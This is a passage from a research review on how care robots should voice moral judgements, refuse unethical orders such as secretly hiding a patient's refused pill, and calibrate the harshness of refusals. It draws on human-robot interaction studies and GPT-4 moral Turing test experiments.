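People blamed the human much more for sacrificing the one miner than for standing back. They blamed the mechanical robot slightly more for standing back than for sacrificing the miner, and slightly more than they blamed a human who stood back. The humanoid robot followed the human pattern, even though people read identical descriptions of the two robots. Malle and Scheutz suggest that a mechanical look makes people think of a robot as more rational and less prone to guilt, so they more readily accept its decision to sacrifice one life for the good of many.

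The effect is small and inconsistent. It disappeared in the earlier experiment when the story used the phrase "toward the single miner" to describe where the train was directed. It also failed to appear in another experiment, with 941 people, and fell just short of statistical significance in the later experiment with drawings. The difference between the two kinds of robot in the earlier experiment could also be due to chance. The effect was limited to blame. When the researchers asked whether the decision was morally wrong, they found no reliable difference between human and robot.

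These experiments are about what a robot does rather than the moral judgements it voices. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) comes closer to addressing voiced judgements, because participants rated robots and humans who advised either action or inaction. On a scale from 0 to 7, moral trust averaged 4.4 for advisors who recommended action and 3.8 for those who recommended inaction. Robots and humans scored equally well overall.

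A designer can't apply these results directly to a patient who refuses her heart drug. The miners on the train presumably want the robot to act, but the patient has told it not to. Her family might well blame a robot more than a nurse for letting her skip the drug, and she might blame it more for interfering, so researchers would have to ask both patients and families.

People also have expectations about which judgements a machine can make. In the three studies of *Perceptions of artificial intelligence system's aptitude to judge morality and competence*, 200 people estimated how plausible it was that an AI had written impressions of someone's behaviour. They generally found this less plausible for impressions of morality than of competence, though in one study the difference appeared only for good behaviour. If patients think the same way, "You've missed two doses this week" will sound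 more natural from a robot than "You're being irresponsible." But the studies date from the first months after ChatGPT's release, and people have heard a lot of moral talk from machines since then.

### The moral uncanny valley

Many people find a robot eerie when it looks almost but not quite human, an effect known as the uncanny valley. University of Helsinki's *The appearance of robots affects our perception* describes research that extends this idea to moral judgements. Participants assessed the same decision made by a human, a traditional-looking robot and two humanoid robots, iRobot and iClooney. They considered the decision less ethically sound when a humanoid robot made it. They assessed the human and the traditional robot similarly, so they did not object to a moral decision just because a robot made it.

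Laakasuo, who led the project, thinks the difficulty may be that people don't know whether to react to a humanoid as an animal, a human or a tool. He and his colleagues called the result a moral uncanny valley and found it in two experiments, in which the robots either followed a moral rule or weighed the consequences.

This is in some tension with Malle and Scheutz's finding that people blame a humanoid robot much as they blame a human. However, the two teams measured different things, and people could blame a robot much as they would a human while thinking less of its decisions. The pictures may also explain part of the difference, because a simple drawing of a humanoid is probably less eerie than a nearly human face. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* reports two further studies, using high-conflict dilemmas, on how the expectations people form from a robot's appearance affect their view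 of its decisions.

The cautious choice for a care robot is to look like a machine. It would avoid the eeriness and probably lose little, since Momen and colleagues found high ratings even for a web client. But people may then expect it to be a cold calculator, as Malle and Scheutz describe. A patient with that expectation may hear "You should take this one" as concern for the ward's statistics, so the robot would have to give her a reason that is clearly about her.

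### The moral Turing test

In a Turing test, a computer passes if human judges cannot tell its answers from a person's. Colin Allen and his colleagues proposed a moral version in 2000, in which the judges try to tell a machine's moral discourse from a human's. A machine could fail this test by giving better answers than the human, so they also suggested a comparative test in which the judges decide whose answers are more moral. The machine passes if it does at least as well as the person.

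Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tried a modified form of both tests on 299 US adults and analysed data from 286 of them. Participants read ten pairs of short passages about why an act was or was not wrong. Some acts caused harm, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and others only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. A student had written one passage in each pair and GPT-4 the other. The researchers chose the best student answers from a class of 68 but used GPT-4's first answer each time.

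Participants did not know at first that a machine had written any of the passages, and only seven guessed it. They rated GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, rational, fair, trustworthy and virtuous than the students', and agreed with them more. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test, with a consistent but modest lead. The median participant rated GPT-4's passage as more trustworthy in only one more pair than the students' passage, and as more intelligent in three more. Participants saw no difference in compassion, which matters more in caring for patients than in discussing philosophy.

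The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked participants to identify it. Between 58 and 82 percent chose correctly, depending on the act, so GPT-4 failed the original test. About 70 percent of participants said the two sources differed in word choice, and as many mentioned length. The higher quality of GPT-4's passages may also have helped participants identify them.

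The blind ratings show that people can find a machine's moral reasons good. But patients know when a robot is speaking to them and have to accept the judgement as the robot's own, a difficulty that a blind test removes. When Aharoni and colleagues asked how willing participants were to consider asking an AI for moral advice, the average answer was 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. This resembles the reluctance that Momen and colleagues found, except that GPT-4's passages were full of reasons. The question was about AI in general, not those passages, but the answers suggest that a care robot will need more than good reasons before patients rely on it.

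*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from a later model, GPT-4o, with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. The paper reports that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the comparison had 900 raters. The same article describes a study in which students, ethics experts and 100 people recruited online saw no significant difference in value between Appiah's advice and GPT-4's.

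The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that someone who reads quickly may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah thought about carefully. This is a strong objection to calling GPT-4o the better ethicist, but a weaker one to calling its advice believable, because patients also hear a robot's remark once and react immediately. The objection still gives hospitals a reason for caution, since they might choose a robot just because patients like its answers.

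Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz object to the moral Turing test because a machine passes it by imitating people. Christian Terwiesch, one of the researchers who compared GPT-4 with Appiah, unintentionally illustrated their point when he told Scientific American that GPT-4 had read many of Appiah's columns and "had learned to pretend to be Dr. Appiah". Someone who impersonates a doctor well might give sound advice about a cold but miss a rare disease, and nobody could tell in advance where the imitation would fail.

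One answer is that people also judge one another's moral competence largely from what they say and do, without seeing how they think. The dilemmas in Terwiesch's study were new to GPT-4, so it was not repeating old columns. Good answers to thousands of varied new cases would be real evidence that a machine could handle the next one. Ten pairs of passages are far too few, and even thousands of good answers would leave it unclear what the machine had taken into account. A hospital that can read the principle behind a robot's verdicts does not have to judge the robot's competence by how well it expresses them.

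### Taking intelligence for morality

People may credit a robot with good moral judgement simply because it seems intelligent. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine studies of this, with 3,895 participants in total. In one, participants read about either a man called Tom or a system called OmegaAI, and were told that experts had rated his or its intelligence as extremely high or very low. They expected both Tom and OmegaAI to be more moral when the rating was high. In another, a pill raised Tom's intelligence to a superhuman level, or a breakthrough in machine learning did the same for OmegaAI. Participants then raised their moral ratings of both, but more for OmegaAI.

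This need not be a mistake if "moral" means knowing what people consider right. Myers and Everett therefore asked separately about moral competence and moral motivation. They defined moral competence more narrowly than Malle and Scheutz do, as understanding norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining why an act was right or wrong. Moral motivation meant wanting to help, avoid harm and be fair. They also told participants to count as intelligence only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those goals were.

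Participants expected a more intelligent agent to have more of both. The expected gain in motivation was about twice as large for OmegaAI as for Tom, relative to how much the answers varied. Greater intelligence also made participants trust OmegaAI a good deal more, but it hardly changed their trust in Tom. However, it made OmegaAI seem only slightly less dangerous in one study and no less dangerous in others.

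Inferring a robot's motives from its intelligence is risky because of what AI safety researchers call the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent can combine high intelligence with almost any goals. Some philosophers reject the thesis, arguing that a rational agent who understands moral reasons must be moved by them to some extent. Myers and Everett don't try to settle the matter. They accept that more capable AI systems currently tend to match human moral intuitions better, but they attribute this largely to the safety training that developers add. A patient who infers good intentions from a robot's clever conversation may therefore be right, but only because of training that she knows nothing about and that another manufacturer might skip.

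These results complicate Malle and Scheutz's conjecture, which tied perceived moral agency to signs of a norm system and at least one other element of moral competence. In Myers and Everett's studies, describing a machine as intelligent was enough to raise people's expectations of its moral motivation, even without any sign that it had norms. A manufacturer could therefore make a care robot's moral remarks more believable by advertising the robot as more intelligent, without improving the remarks themselves.

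Some people refuse to see a machine as a moral agent whatever it does. In Malle and Scheutz's three experiments, between 23 and 36 percent of participants explicitly rejected artificial agents as targets of blame. Designers can't rely on how an average patient would respond, because one patient may hear a robot's "you should" as a recording while another hears it as the opinion of someone who wishes her well.

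### Voice and body

Delivery is the goal with the least evidence. Aharoni and colleagues used written passages, and Malle and Scheutz used drawings. Momen and colleagues did compare a robot with a web page, but the two differ in so many ways that the comparison cannot isolate the effect of tone or posture. Terwiesch says that the appeal of a language model's moral advice is hard to separate from its delivery.

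PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which participants read a scenario where either lives or something less serious was at stake. A chatbot then gave a prepared answer that either accepted a harmful trade-off or refused to cause harm. Participants rated the chatbot's moral agency, capacity for moral emotions and trustworthiness. No conversational cue guaranteed trust by itself, and the researchers were surprised that conversational style did not. This suggests that a warm manner will not make up for a poor judgement, but the finding may not hold for robots, which can have posture and gaze as chatbots do not.

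A more direct, inexpensive experiment would have a robot say "You should take this one" about a vitamin and about a heart drug, each time in a flat, a concerned and an indignant voice. Listeners would rate separately whether the remark was fitting and whether the robot seemed to mean it. They would probably find the concerned voice right for the heart drug and slightly absurd for the vitamin. Without such results, designers have to rely mainly on Malle and Scheutz's expectation that a cold assessment of a serious wrong could upset people, and on common sense. Common sense suggests, for example, that a patient is unlikely to take a warning about her heart seriously if the robot keeps folding towels while it speaks.

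### Is an indignant robot deceiving people?

When a patient hides her pills and her nurse sounds indignant, the patient learns that the nurse cares, since people seldom get angry about things that don't matter to them. She may draw the same conclusion about an indignant robot. But a designer chose the robot's tone, and if the robot has no concern for her, the designer has misled her. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins make a similar complaint about calling robots "moral".

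Aharoni and colleagues raise a related worry, suggesting that language models often produce what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls bullshit, which is persuasion without regard for what is true. The charge fits a model that invents a frightening reason to get someone to swallow a pill. It fits much less well if the robot reports a verdict that a reasoner derived from the doctor's instructions, because the facts then determine what the robot says. Such a robot is sincere in the limited sense that it says what it has concluded, even if it feels nothing about it.

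Defenders of the talking robot can reply that a norm may be sound no matter who states it. A printed warning against doubling the dose is good advice even though the label has no feelings. If missing the heart drug is dangerous and the patient wants to stay out of hospital, "You shouldn't skip this one" is as sound from a robot as from a nurse. The patient can check the reason without knowing anything about the speaker's feelings.

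This is a good defence of the sentence but not of the tone. Red ink on a label can show that a warning is serious without suggesting feelings, whereas an indignant voice conveys both seriousness and personal concern. The defence is also weaker for some sentences, such as "You owe it to your daughter to keep fighting", which depends heavily on who is speaking, as we would expect from Sparrow's argument about moral authority.

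The false belief to worry about is that an indignant robot is on the patient's side. Defenders might argue that such a robot deceives nobody, because people in Malle and Scheutz's later experiment credited robots with very little capacity for fear, pain or pleasure. Patients might therefore listen to it as they would to an actor. But Myers and Everett's participants readily expected an intelligent AI to want to help people, and someone can believe that while denying that the machine feels pain. Patients with dementia may be especially likely to believe that the robot is on their side.

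The two sides would allow the care robot to say different things about the heart drug.

| The robot's words | Critics who fear deception | Defenders of stated norms |
|---|---|---|
| "Missing this drug could put you in hospital." | Yes | Yes |
| "You shouldn't skip this one, because missing it could put you in hospital." | Yes, in a neutral voice | Yes, in a serious voice |
| "It would be wrong to skip this one," in an indignant voice | No, because the tone suggests concern | Yes, if the norm is sound and the matter is serious enough |
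| "I'm so worried about you." | No | No, because this is a claim about the robot and not a norm |

They agree on more than the word "deception" suggests, and a hospital should look for a compromise in the second row. A robot can show that a matter is serious by stopping what it is doing, turning to the patient and speaking slowly, without strongly suggesting that its feelings are hurt. The critics have the better argument about indignation. Indignation gives patients no reason they could check, and if it got them to take their pills more often than a serious voice did, that would probably be because they believed the robot minded.

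## How a robot should refuse an order or object to what someone does

Suppose a patient has refused her heart drug, and her daughter tells the care robot to crush the pill into some pudding and say nothing. The daughter means well, but she is asking the robot to deceive the patient and override her refusal. If the robot won't obey, it has to tell the daughter, and it must choose how strongly to word its refusal and what reason to give.

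### Checks before a robot obeys

*Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) lists five conditions that an order should meet before a robot accepts it. The robot must know how to do the task, be physically able to do it and be free to do it now. Its role must oblige it to obey, and the act must not violate a norm. Most earlier robots could refuse an order only when they lacked the knowledge or ability to carry it out.

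When a robot refuses an order, its reply should depend on which condition fails, because what the person should do next differs in each case. The table applies the five conditions to orders a care robot might hear, with replies invented for illustration.

| Condition that fails | Order | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | "Set up her new inhaler." | "I don't know how to do that." |
| Ability | "Get the box from the top shelf." | "I can't reach that shelf." |
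| Timing | "Read her the newspaper." | "I'm handing out medicines until nine." |
| Role | "Come and carry my bags," from another patient's visitor | "I have to stay on this ward." |
| Permission | "Hide the pill in her pudding." | "I won't hide it, because she has refused it." |

A robot's role is an easily overlooked reason for it to refuse an order. In *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) imagine a care home resident who asks a robot to come to her room. A robot that always obeys residents will follow her, even if its job is to stay available in the common area.

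Briggs and Scheutz built the conditions into DIARC, a control system for robots. The program first checks whether it has a script or plan for the order. If it has none, the robot replies, "Sorry, I do not know how to do that." Next, the program decides whether to adopt the order as a goal, using this rule:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

The robot adopts a person's goal if it is obliged to achieve it and has no permission to refuse. Obligations depend on the rank of the person giving the order. A supervisor can order most things, but only an administrator can order certain reserved ones. In this first version, the robot has permission to refuse only if the act might harm someone, including the robot itself. If the robot adopts the goal but fails to achieve it, it reports the cause, or says "Sorry, I cannot do that" if it has no record of one.

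In a demonstration, a person told a small humanoid robot standing on a desk to walk forward. Its sonar found no surface ahead, so the attempt failed, and the robot replied, "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead." When the person repeated the order, the robot had already detected the edge, so the order failed the permission check instead, and the robot said, "But, it is unsafe." The person promised to catch it and gave the order a third time, and the robot walked forward.

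A robot should accept corrections from people who know more than it does, but this one took the person's word. The daughter could just as easily say "her doctor agreed to this", so a hospital would have to specify who can lift which restrictions and how the robot can confirm that they have.

Checking ability before permission also causes a problem. A robot with no script for crushing pills would tell the daughter that it doesn't know how, and she might offer to show it. *Agency and Influence* (Jackson, 2022) recommends giving a moral reason even when inability is the more immediate obstacle, because otherwise the robot may seem to condone the order. The robot should therefore check permission before it says it lacks the skill.

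### Do people give way when a robot protests?

A refusal achieves little if people just repeat the order until the robot obeys. Briggs and colleagues describe an experiment in which Briggs and Scheutz tested this. Participants watched a robot finish building a tower of red soda cans, then told it to knock over towers of different colours. The robot knocked over the others without complaint but protested when told to knock over the red one. If the person insisted, it kept protesting and eventually showed signs of distress. After three repeated requests, it obeyed.

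When the robot protested, nearly all participants who still had other towers left sent it to one of those instead. Those who came back to the red tower usually repeated the order. But between a third and a half of participants ended the task before the robot ran out of refusals.

Later versions of the experiment changed the robot. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, Briggs, Gessell and colleagues (2014) report initial results in which people behaved much the same whether or not the robot was humanoid. Malle and Scheutz, however, found that a humanoid look can change how much people blame a robot. In *When Robots Object*, Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz found that the robot's objections also worked when they were written rather than spoken.

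These were Wizard of Oz studies, so they cannot show whether a robot would protest at the right time. The stakes were also trivial, since nobody is harmed if a tower of cans stays up. The daughter thinks her mother may end up in hospital, so she will probably push harder than the participants did. The robot should not give in after three requests.

Displays of distress are a poor model for a care robot because, like an indignant voice, they suggest feelings the robot doesn't have. The experiment also doesn't show whether people stopped because they respected the objection, felt sorry for the robot or lost interest in the tower. A care robot needs people to respect the objection, since the daughter should leave the pudding alone for her mother's sake, not the robot's.

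### A question that sounds like consent

A robot can also undermine a norm by accident. Suppose there are two pills on the tray when the daughter says, "Hide her pill in the pudding," and the robot asks, "The white one or the yellow one?" She will reasonably conclude that it is willing to hide one of them.

Robots make this mistake because many are programmed to ask for clarification as soon as a phrase could refer to more than one object, and to start moral reasoning only after the person has answered. Even if the robot then refuses, it has already sounded willing. Jackson and Williams explain this impression with the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that cooperative speakers ask only for relevant information. The daughter's answer would be irrelevant if the robot would refuse to hide either pill, so she assumes that it would hide at least one of them. A later refusal to hide the white pill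 doesn't fully correct this, because it leaves open whether the robot would hide the yellow one.

Jackson and Williams tested the effect in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (2019). They showed 58 people in the United States videos set in a laboratory with a humanoid robot called Pepper. In the first video, Pepper says that a colleague's experiment has been running all night on one of two computers. Participants then rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer, and how permissible the robot would think it was, from 1 (impermissible) to 7 (permissible). Most thought knocking one over was unacceptable.

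Half of the participants then saw a person tell Pepper to knock over "the computer" and Pepper ask whether to knock over the left one or the right one. The other half saw the same exchange about inspecting a computer. Everyone then answered the two questions again.

Participants who heard about knocking over a computer came to think the robot more willing to accept the damage, and they also found it more acceptable themselves. Both ratings rose by about one standard deviation more than in the other group, which is a large effect. The results were more than 300 times as likely if the groups really differed than if they did not (Bayes factors of 331 for the robot's supposed view and 310 for the participants' own). Earlier studies, in which people only read such conversations, had similar results.

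It is less clear that the robot's question caused the change. The two groups heard different orders as well as different questions, so participants may have become more accepting because someone who worked in the laboratory casually asked the robot to knock over a computer. Perhaps participants assumed the computer was broken. Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the order itself, or repeated exposure to the idea, could explain the results. The study also measured only opinions, so it doesn't show that anyone would treat laboratory equipment worse afterwards.

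### Asking without agreeing

Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, moved the moral check to before the question. When an order is ambiguous, their program lists every likely interpretation. For each one, it makes a temporary copy of what the robot knows about the world and simulates carrying out the order there. If the simulation requires a forbidden act or leads to a forbidden state, the program rejects that interpretation and records the reason. It also rejects interpretations that the robot could not carry out. What the robot says depends on how many interpretations are left:

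- If none are left, it explains why it cannot do any of them.
- If one is left, it says that it assumes the person meant this one, and begins.
- If several are left, it asks which of these the person meant and doesn't offer the others.

Jackson and Williams demonstrate this with a simulated robot that can see a red notebook, a green notebook, a plastic vase and a fragile vase. It is not allowed to destroy anything or pick up the fragile vase. If someone says "Get the notebook", it asks which one. If someone says "Destroy the notebook", it refuses to destroy either one. If someone tells it to get "the vase", it says that it assumes they want the plastic one, explains that it cannot get the other, and fetches the plastic vase. A robot with a rule against hiding medicine would likewise refuse the daughter's order for both pills, and would not ask which one she meant.

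They then showed 80 people one of two videos. In both, the first person to arrive at the office decides they deserve a bonus and tells Pepper to steal "the cash box". In one video, Pepper asks whether to steal the green box or the red one. In the other, Pepper gives the new program's reply, that it cannot steal either box because "'steal' is forbidden action".

Despite the clumsy wording, participants thought the refusing robot was more intelligent and its reply more appropriate. They were also more likely to believe that it considered the theft wrong (Bayes factor about 12,900). They judged the theft less acceptable than the other group did, and the evidence for this difference was strong (Bayes factor about 19), though far weaker than for what they thought about the robot.

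This experiment fixes the main weakness of the earlier one. Both groups heard the same order, so only the robot's reply can explain the difference. But the experiment doesn't show whether the question weakened the norm or the refusal strengthened it. A third group whose video stopped right after the order would help answer this. Jackson concedes that the difference might have been smaller if the first video had continued until the robot refused to steal the box, though he doubts it would have disappeared.

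A designer hardly needs to know which of the two replies changed people's minds, because checking permission first avoids the risk either way. But the method has practical limits. An order like "Take the thing to the place" might have thousands of interpretations, too many to simulate or list aloud. And if dozens are forbidden and only one is harmless, the robot has less reason to assume the person meant the harmless one.

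That assumption is especially risky with medicine. Suppose the patient asks for "the white one" when there are two white pills on the tray, a vitamin and a second dose of a drug she has already taken. The robot would say it assumes she means the vitamin and hand it over. If she missed the explanation, she might believe she had taken the drug twice. Jackson and Williams suggest that a robot should wait for confirmation where a wrong assumption could have very serious consequences, as it surely could on a medication round.

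A robot that runs on a language model could make the same mistake even without a separate program for clarification, since "which one?" is a natural response to an ambiguous request. Tests of whether a model asks for help, such as ASIMOV-Agentic, should therefore also check what the model's questions imply.

### How harsh should a refusal be?

In politeness theory, a person's "face" is the public image they want to protect. It includes the wish for approval (positive face) and the wish to act without interference (negative face). A robot that refuses an order on moral grounds can threaten both, because it shows disapproval of what the person wants and stops them from getting it. Jackson and his colleagues expected people to prefer refusals that threaten face in proportion to how wrong the order is.

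They tested this in an experiment first published in 2019, in which 58 participants in the United States watched videos of the robot Pepper teaching two students the board game Battleship. One student leaves to take a phone call, and the other asks Pepper either to give a hint about how to win or to check whether there is money in the absent student's wallet. Pepper responds with a mild question, such as "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?", or with a rebuke, such as "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!"

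Each participant saw all four combinations and rated how harsh the reply was on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 was ideal. They also rated how likeable the robot was.

| Request | Mild question | Rebuke |
|---|---|---|
| A hint about the game | About right | Much too harsh, and the robot became less likeable |
| A look in the wallet | Perhaps too mild | About right |

The researchers had predicted this pattern, but the evidence that the rebuke was too harsh for the hint (a Bayes factor of about 89,000) was much stronger than the evidence that the mild question was too soft for the wallet (2.7). Only the rebuke over the hint clearly made the robot less likeable. Jackson concludes that a robot that is unsure should choose the milder response.

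This advice is sensible if the aim is for the robot to be liked. But when the daughter wants to deceive her mother, the robot also has to make sure the daughter understands that the answer is no. Neither reply in the experiment contained a plain refusal, and if the care robot asks "Are you sure I should hide it?", the daughter can just say yes.

The rebuke was both more direct and more critical of the person, but a designer can separate these qualities. A robot could say "I won't hide it, because she has refused it", which is direct without criticising the daughter and would probably suit her better than either of Pepper's replies. According to Briggs and colleagues, earlier research found very polite wording persuasive when robots talk to children, but less persuasive than direct, assertive wording in healthcare.

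If a robot isn't sure that a person is doing anything wrong, it should soften its reply or first ask a question to find out. For example, a patient whose pill is to be hidden in her pudding may have asked for this because she has trouble swallowing. The robot could ask, "Does she know it will be in there?" This also makes clear what the robot would object to, which asking "The white one or the yellow one?" would not.

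The team repeated the Battleship experiment with 118 participants and varied whether the robot and the student giving the order presented as male or female. After a strong refusal, men liked a male-presenting robot more and a female-presenting one less. Participants found the robot too polite when it refused a man, and not harsh enough when his request was serious. Women preferred the robot to refuse people of its own gender.

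The robot should give the daughter the same answer it would give a son. A designer who only wanted high ratings would make female-voiced robots refuse more meekly and have every robot speak more harshly to men. The ratings only reflect what people expect, and some of those expectations are prejudices that a hospital should not build into its robots.

### Calculating the right strength

A robot that adjusts its wording needs a way to choose between sentences. Briggs and colleagues describe a program that generates several candidates and ranks them by criteria such as politeness, weighted according to the situation. How to set the weights is an open question. Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*, propose a simple formula for balancing the moral good a reply does against the embarrassment it causes.

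The value of a reply, U, is the sum of its moral value M and its social value S. In slightly simplified notation:

U = M + S

M = Σ (|a − bᵢ| − |a − c|)

S = −Σ (wᵢ × f)

Σ means that the robot adds up the result for every observer, including the person who violated the norm. In the formula, a is the actual gravity of the violation, bᵢ is the gravity observer i believes it has, and c is the gravity the reply conveys. The first difference in M therefore measures how wrong the observer was before the reply, and the second measures how wrong the reply is. A reply scores well if it corrects people's views and badly if it misleads them. In the social part, f is how much the reply threatens the violator's face, and wᵢ is how much the violator cares about looking good in front of observer i.

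In an example with invented numbers, the daughter gives her order while her brother is in the room. Hiding the pill has a gravity of 8 out of 10, but she thinks it is 3 and her brother thinks it is 5. She cares about looking good in front of him (w = 1) and half as much about her own view of herself (w = 0.5).

| Reply | Conveys (c) | Face threat (f) | Moral value | Social value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
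| "Are you sure I should hide it?" | 4 | 1 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| "I won't hide it, because she has refused it." | 8 | 3 | 8 | −4.5 | 3.5 |
| "What a shameful thing to ask!" | 10 | 6 | 4 | −9 | −5 |

The plain refusal conveys exactly the right gravity, so it corrects the daughter's view by 5 points and her brother's by 3, for a moral value of 8. Its social value is −(3 × 0.5 + 3 × 1), or −4.5. The robot chooses this refusal because it has the highest total.

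If her brother's opinion mattered four times as much to the daughter, the plain refusal's total would fall to −5.5 and the mild question's to −4.5. The robot would choose the mild question, even though it makes the order sound only half as serious as it is. To discourage this, Wen and Williams add a penalty for dishonesty, β × |a − c|, which the robot subtracts once for each observer. With β = 1, the mild question drops to −12.5 while the plain refusal stays at −5.5, so the robot chooses the refusal again. Wen and Williams suggest that the penalty could depend on the robot's role and be larger for a teacher than for a tour guide. A carer presumably needs a large penalty too.

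They call the model naive and use it mainly to show what a better one would need:

- **The size of the audience.** The formula adds the same embarrassment for each new observer of equal importance. In reality, losing face in front of twelve people instead of two is a big difference, but 112 instead of 102 is hardly any.
- **Different kinds of observer.** Correcting the person who violated the norm may matter more than correcting a bystander. A bystander who has unknowingly done the same thing may also feel accused.
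- **The victim.** Victims may be glad that the robot spoke up, or they may feel that it has made them look helpless and taken away their chance to defend themselves.
- **The benefits of embarrassment.** The formula treats all embarrassment as harm, but some of it may comfort the victim or help the violator learn.

The robot also needs a value for the actual gravity, a, even though communities and individuals disagree about it. Wen and Williams suggest asking the people in a particular community which norms they follow. The formula also assumes that everyone who hears the robot fully accepts its assessment. That seems optimistic, since people who refuse to see a machine as a moral agent may not accept moral correction from one.

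The difficulty about victims matters especially at the bedside. The patient has already shown that she wants to make her own decisions, so she may prefer to talk to her daughter herself. The robot can refuse to hide the pill without lecturing the daughter on her mother's behalf.

The formula also covers objections to behaviour that doesn't involve the robot. In Wen and Williams's example, a team member insults a colleague for making a mistake. The robot has to respond to an order, but it can stay silent about an insult. If it commented on every rude remark, patients and staff would feel watched. Wen and Williams worry about robots that police norms, and about governments using them for surveillance. A care robot should therefore need a stronger reason to object to someone's behaviour than to refuse an order, such as a risk of harm to a patient.

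### Rules, roles and blame

When the robot refuses the daughter, it can cite a general rule: "Nobody may secretly give a patient medicine she has refused." It can also appeal to its role: "My job is to give her the medicines she agrees to take." Williams and colleagues have explored the second approach through Confucian role ethics, which bases duties on relationships, such as that between a carer and a patient. Briggs and colleagues suggest that robots may need both a set of norms and a network of roles, along with the actions that count as benevolent in each role.

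A rule is easier to check and applies to everyone, but on its own it may sound bureaucratic. Pepper's statement that "steal" is a forbidden action doesn't explain why stealing is wrong. An appeal to a role can supply the reason by reminding the daughter that her mother depends on the robot to be open about what she is taking. It also makes the refusal less accusatory, because the robot is talking about its own job.

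The daughter can also appeal to a role, by saying that looking after her mother is her job as a daughter. The robot then needs a way to decide which role takes priority, probably a rule, such as one that lets a competent patient decide for herself. The robot must also appeal to a role it really has, such as handing out the mother's medicines, because a claim to be her friend may be false.

A robot's role also affects the wording. Wen and two colleagues have worked on generating replies for robots that act as teachers, teammates, subordinates and friends. A robot that teaches student nurses could explain at length why hiding medicine is wrong, but the daughter would probably resent the same lecture from a machine she thinks of as the ward's assistant.

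The robot must also decide whether to blame her. Briggs and colleagues point out that an order to do something wrong involves two violations, the act itself and asking someone else to do it. They contrast "I would be a bad robot if I did that!" with "You're a bad person for asking me to do that!", which puts all the blame on the person. They propose that robots use a model of how people assign blame, such as one by Malle and colleagues, in which blame for an intentional act depends on the person's reasons. The daughter intends to deceive her mother, but she is trying to keep her out of hospital, so she deserves much less blame than someone who wants to steal the pills. The robot would also have to consider whether its status allows it to express the blame a person deserves.

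Wen and Williams cite an argument by Zhu and colleagues (2020) that blaming people in a rebuke could help them cultivate their "heart of shame", which is part of becoming a better person in Confucian ethics. On this view, a robot that always spares people's feelings denies them a chance to improve. Harsh words may also be easier to remember. But Wen and Williams warn that a robot that valued these benefits too highly might look for opportunities to shame people in public.

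The Battleship experiment gives little support to the case for rebukes. Participants found the hint and the look in the wallet just as permissible after a rebuke as after a mild question, so they learned nothing more about the norm from the harsher wording. However, they watched someone else being rebuked, and shame is supposed to improve the person who feels it. To test that, researchers would have to rebuke the people who gave the orders and check whether they behaved differently later.

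Until someone has done this, a care robot should rarely blame people. If it shames the daughter in front of her brother, she may stop visiting, or hide the pill herself once the robot leaves. A rebuke is easier to justify when a visitor has ignored one refusal and again orders the robot to hand over a patient's painkillers, but even then calling the nurse would protect the patient better.

Verbal abuse differs from a bad order in that there is often nothing to refuse. If a patient makes a sexist remark to a robot with a female voice and the robot answers cheerfully, listeners may conclude that such remarks are acceptable, much as they may after a careless clarification question. Winkle, Jackson and colleagues (2022) ran a cross-cultural experiment to find ways a female-presenting robot could respond without reinforcing sexist stereotypes or losing credibility. Jackson reports that a couple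 of styles looked promising.

Likeability would be a particularly bad guide in such cases. In the repeated Battleship experiment, men liked the female-presenting robot less after a strong refusal. A designer who followed their ratings would make the robot respond meekly to sexism, which is the stereotype its replies are supposed to avoid. The robot can object without claiming that the remark hurt it. For example, it can say "We don't talk to people like that on this ward," which states a norm that also protects the nurses. If the patient has dementia and may not understand what he is saying, the robot should change the subject without blaming him.

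## How a robot's moral advice changes what people decide

*Robots in the moral loop* (2025) reports a field study in which 62 US military cadets spent three months running simulated missions with an assistant that gathered intelligence, checked targets and analysed threats. Researchers randomly assigned a robot with a lifelike face to 41 cadets and a human assistant to the other 21. Afterwards, the assistant gave each cadet moral advice. The robot acted as an artificial moral advisor, a machine that recommends what a person ought to do and leaves the decision to that person. A robot that refuses an order, by contrast, decides only what it will do itself.

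The advice was about an imaginary war in which soldiers, civilians or some of both had to die. Cadets chose among five options, scored from 1 (sacrifice all the soldiers to save all the civilians) to 5 (the reverse), with three compromises in between. Option 5 had the fewest deaths overall. Each cadet decided three times: without advice, after advice to keep total deaths as low as possible, and after the opposite advice to keep civilian deaths as low as possible, even if more soldiers died.

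| | Robot assistant | Human assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer after the first advice | 20 of 41 | 10 of 21 |
| Of these, changed it again after the opposite advice | 18 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
| Median score without advice | 2 | 2 |
| Median score after the first advice | 3 | 3 |
| Median score after the opposite advice | 2 | 1 |

About half of the cadets changed their answer after the first advice, whoever gave it. Of these 30, 16 eventually returned to their original answer. *Robots in the moral loop* describes the other 14 as having made a lasting change, but nearly all of them changed in a way that the first advice had not recommended. Only one cadet in the whole study finished more willing to sacrifice civilians than at the start, while 19 finished less willing, so at least 13 of the 14 must have become more protective of civilians.

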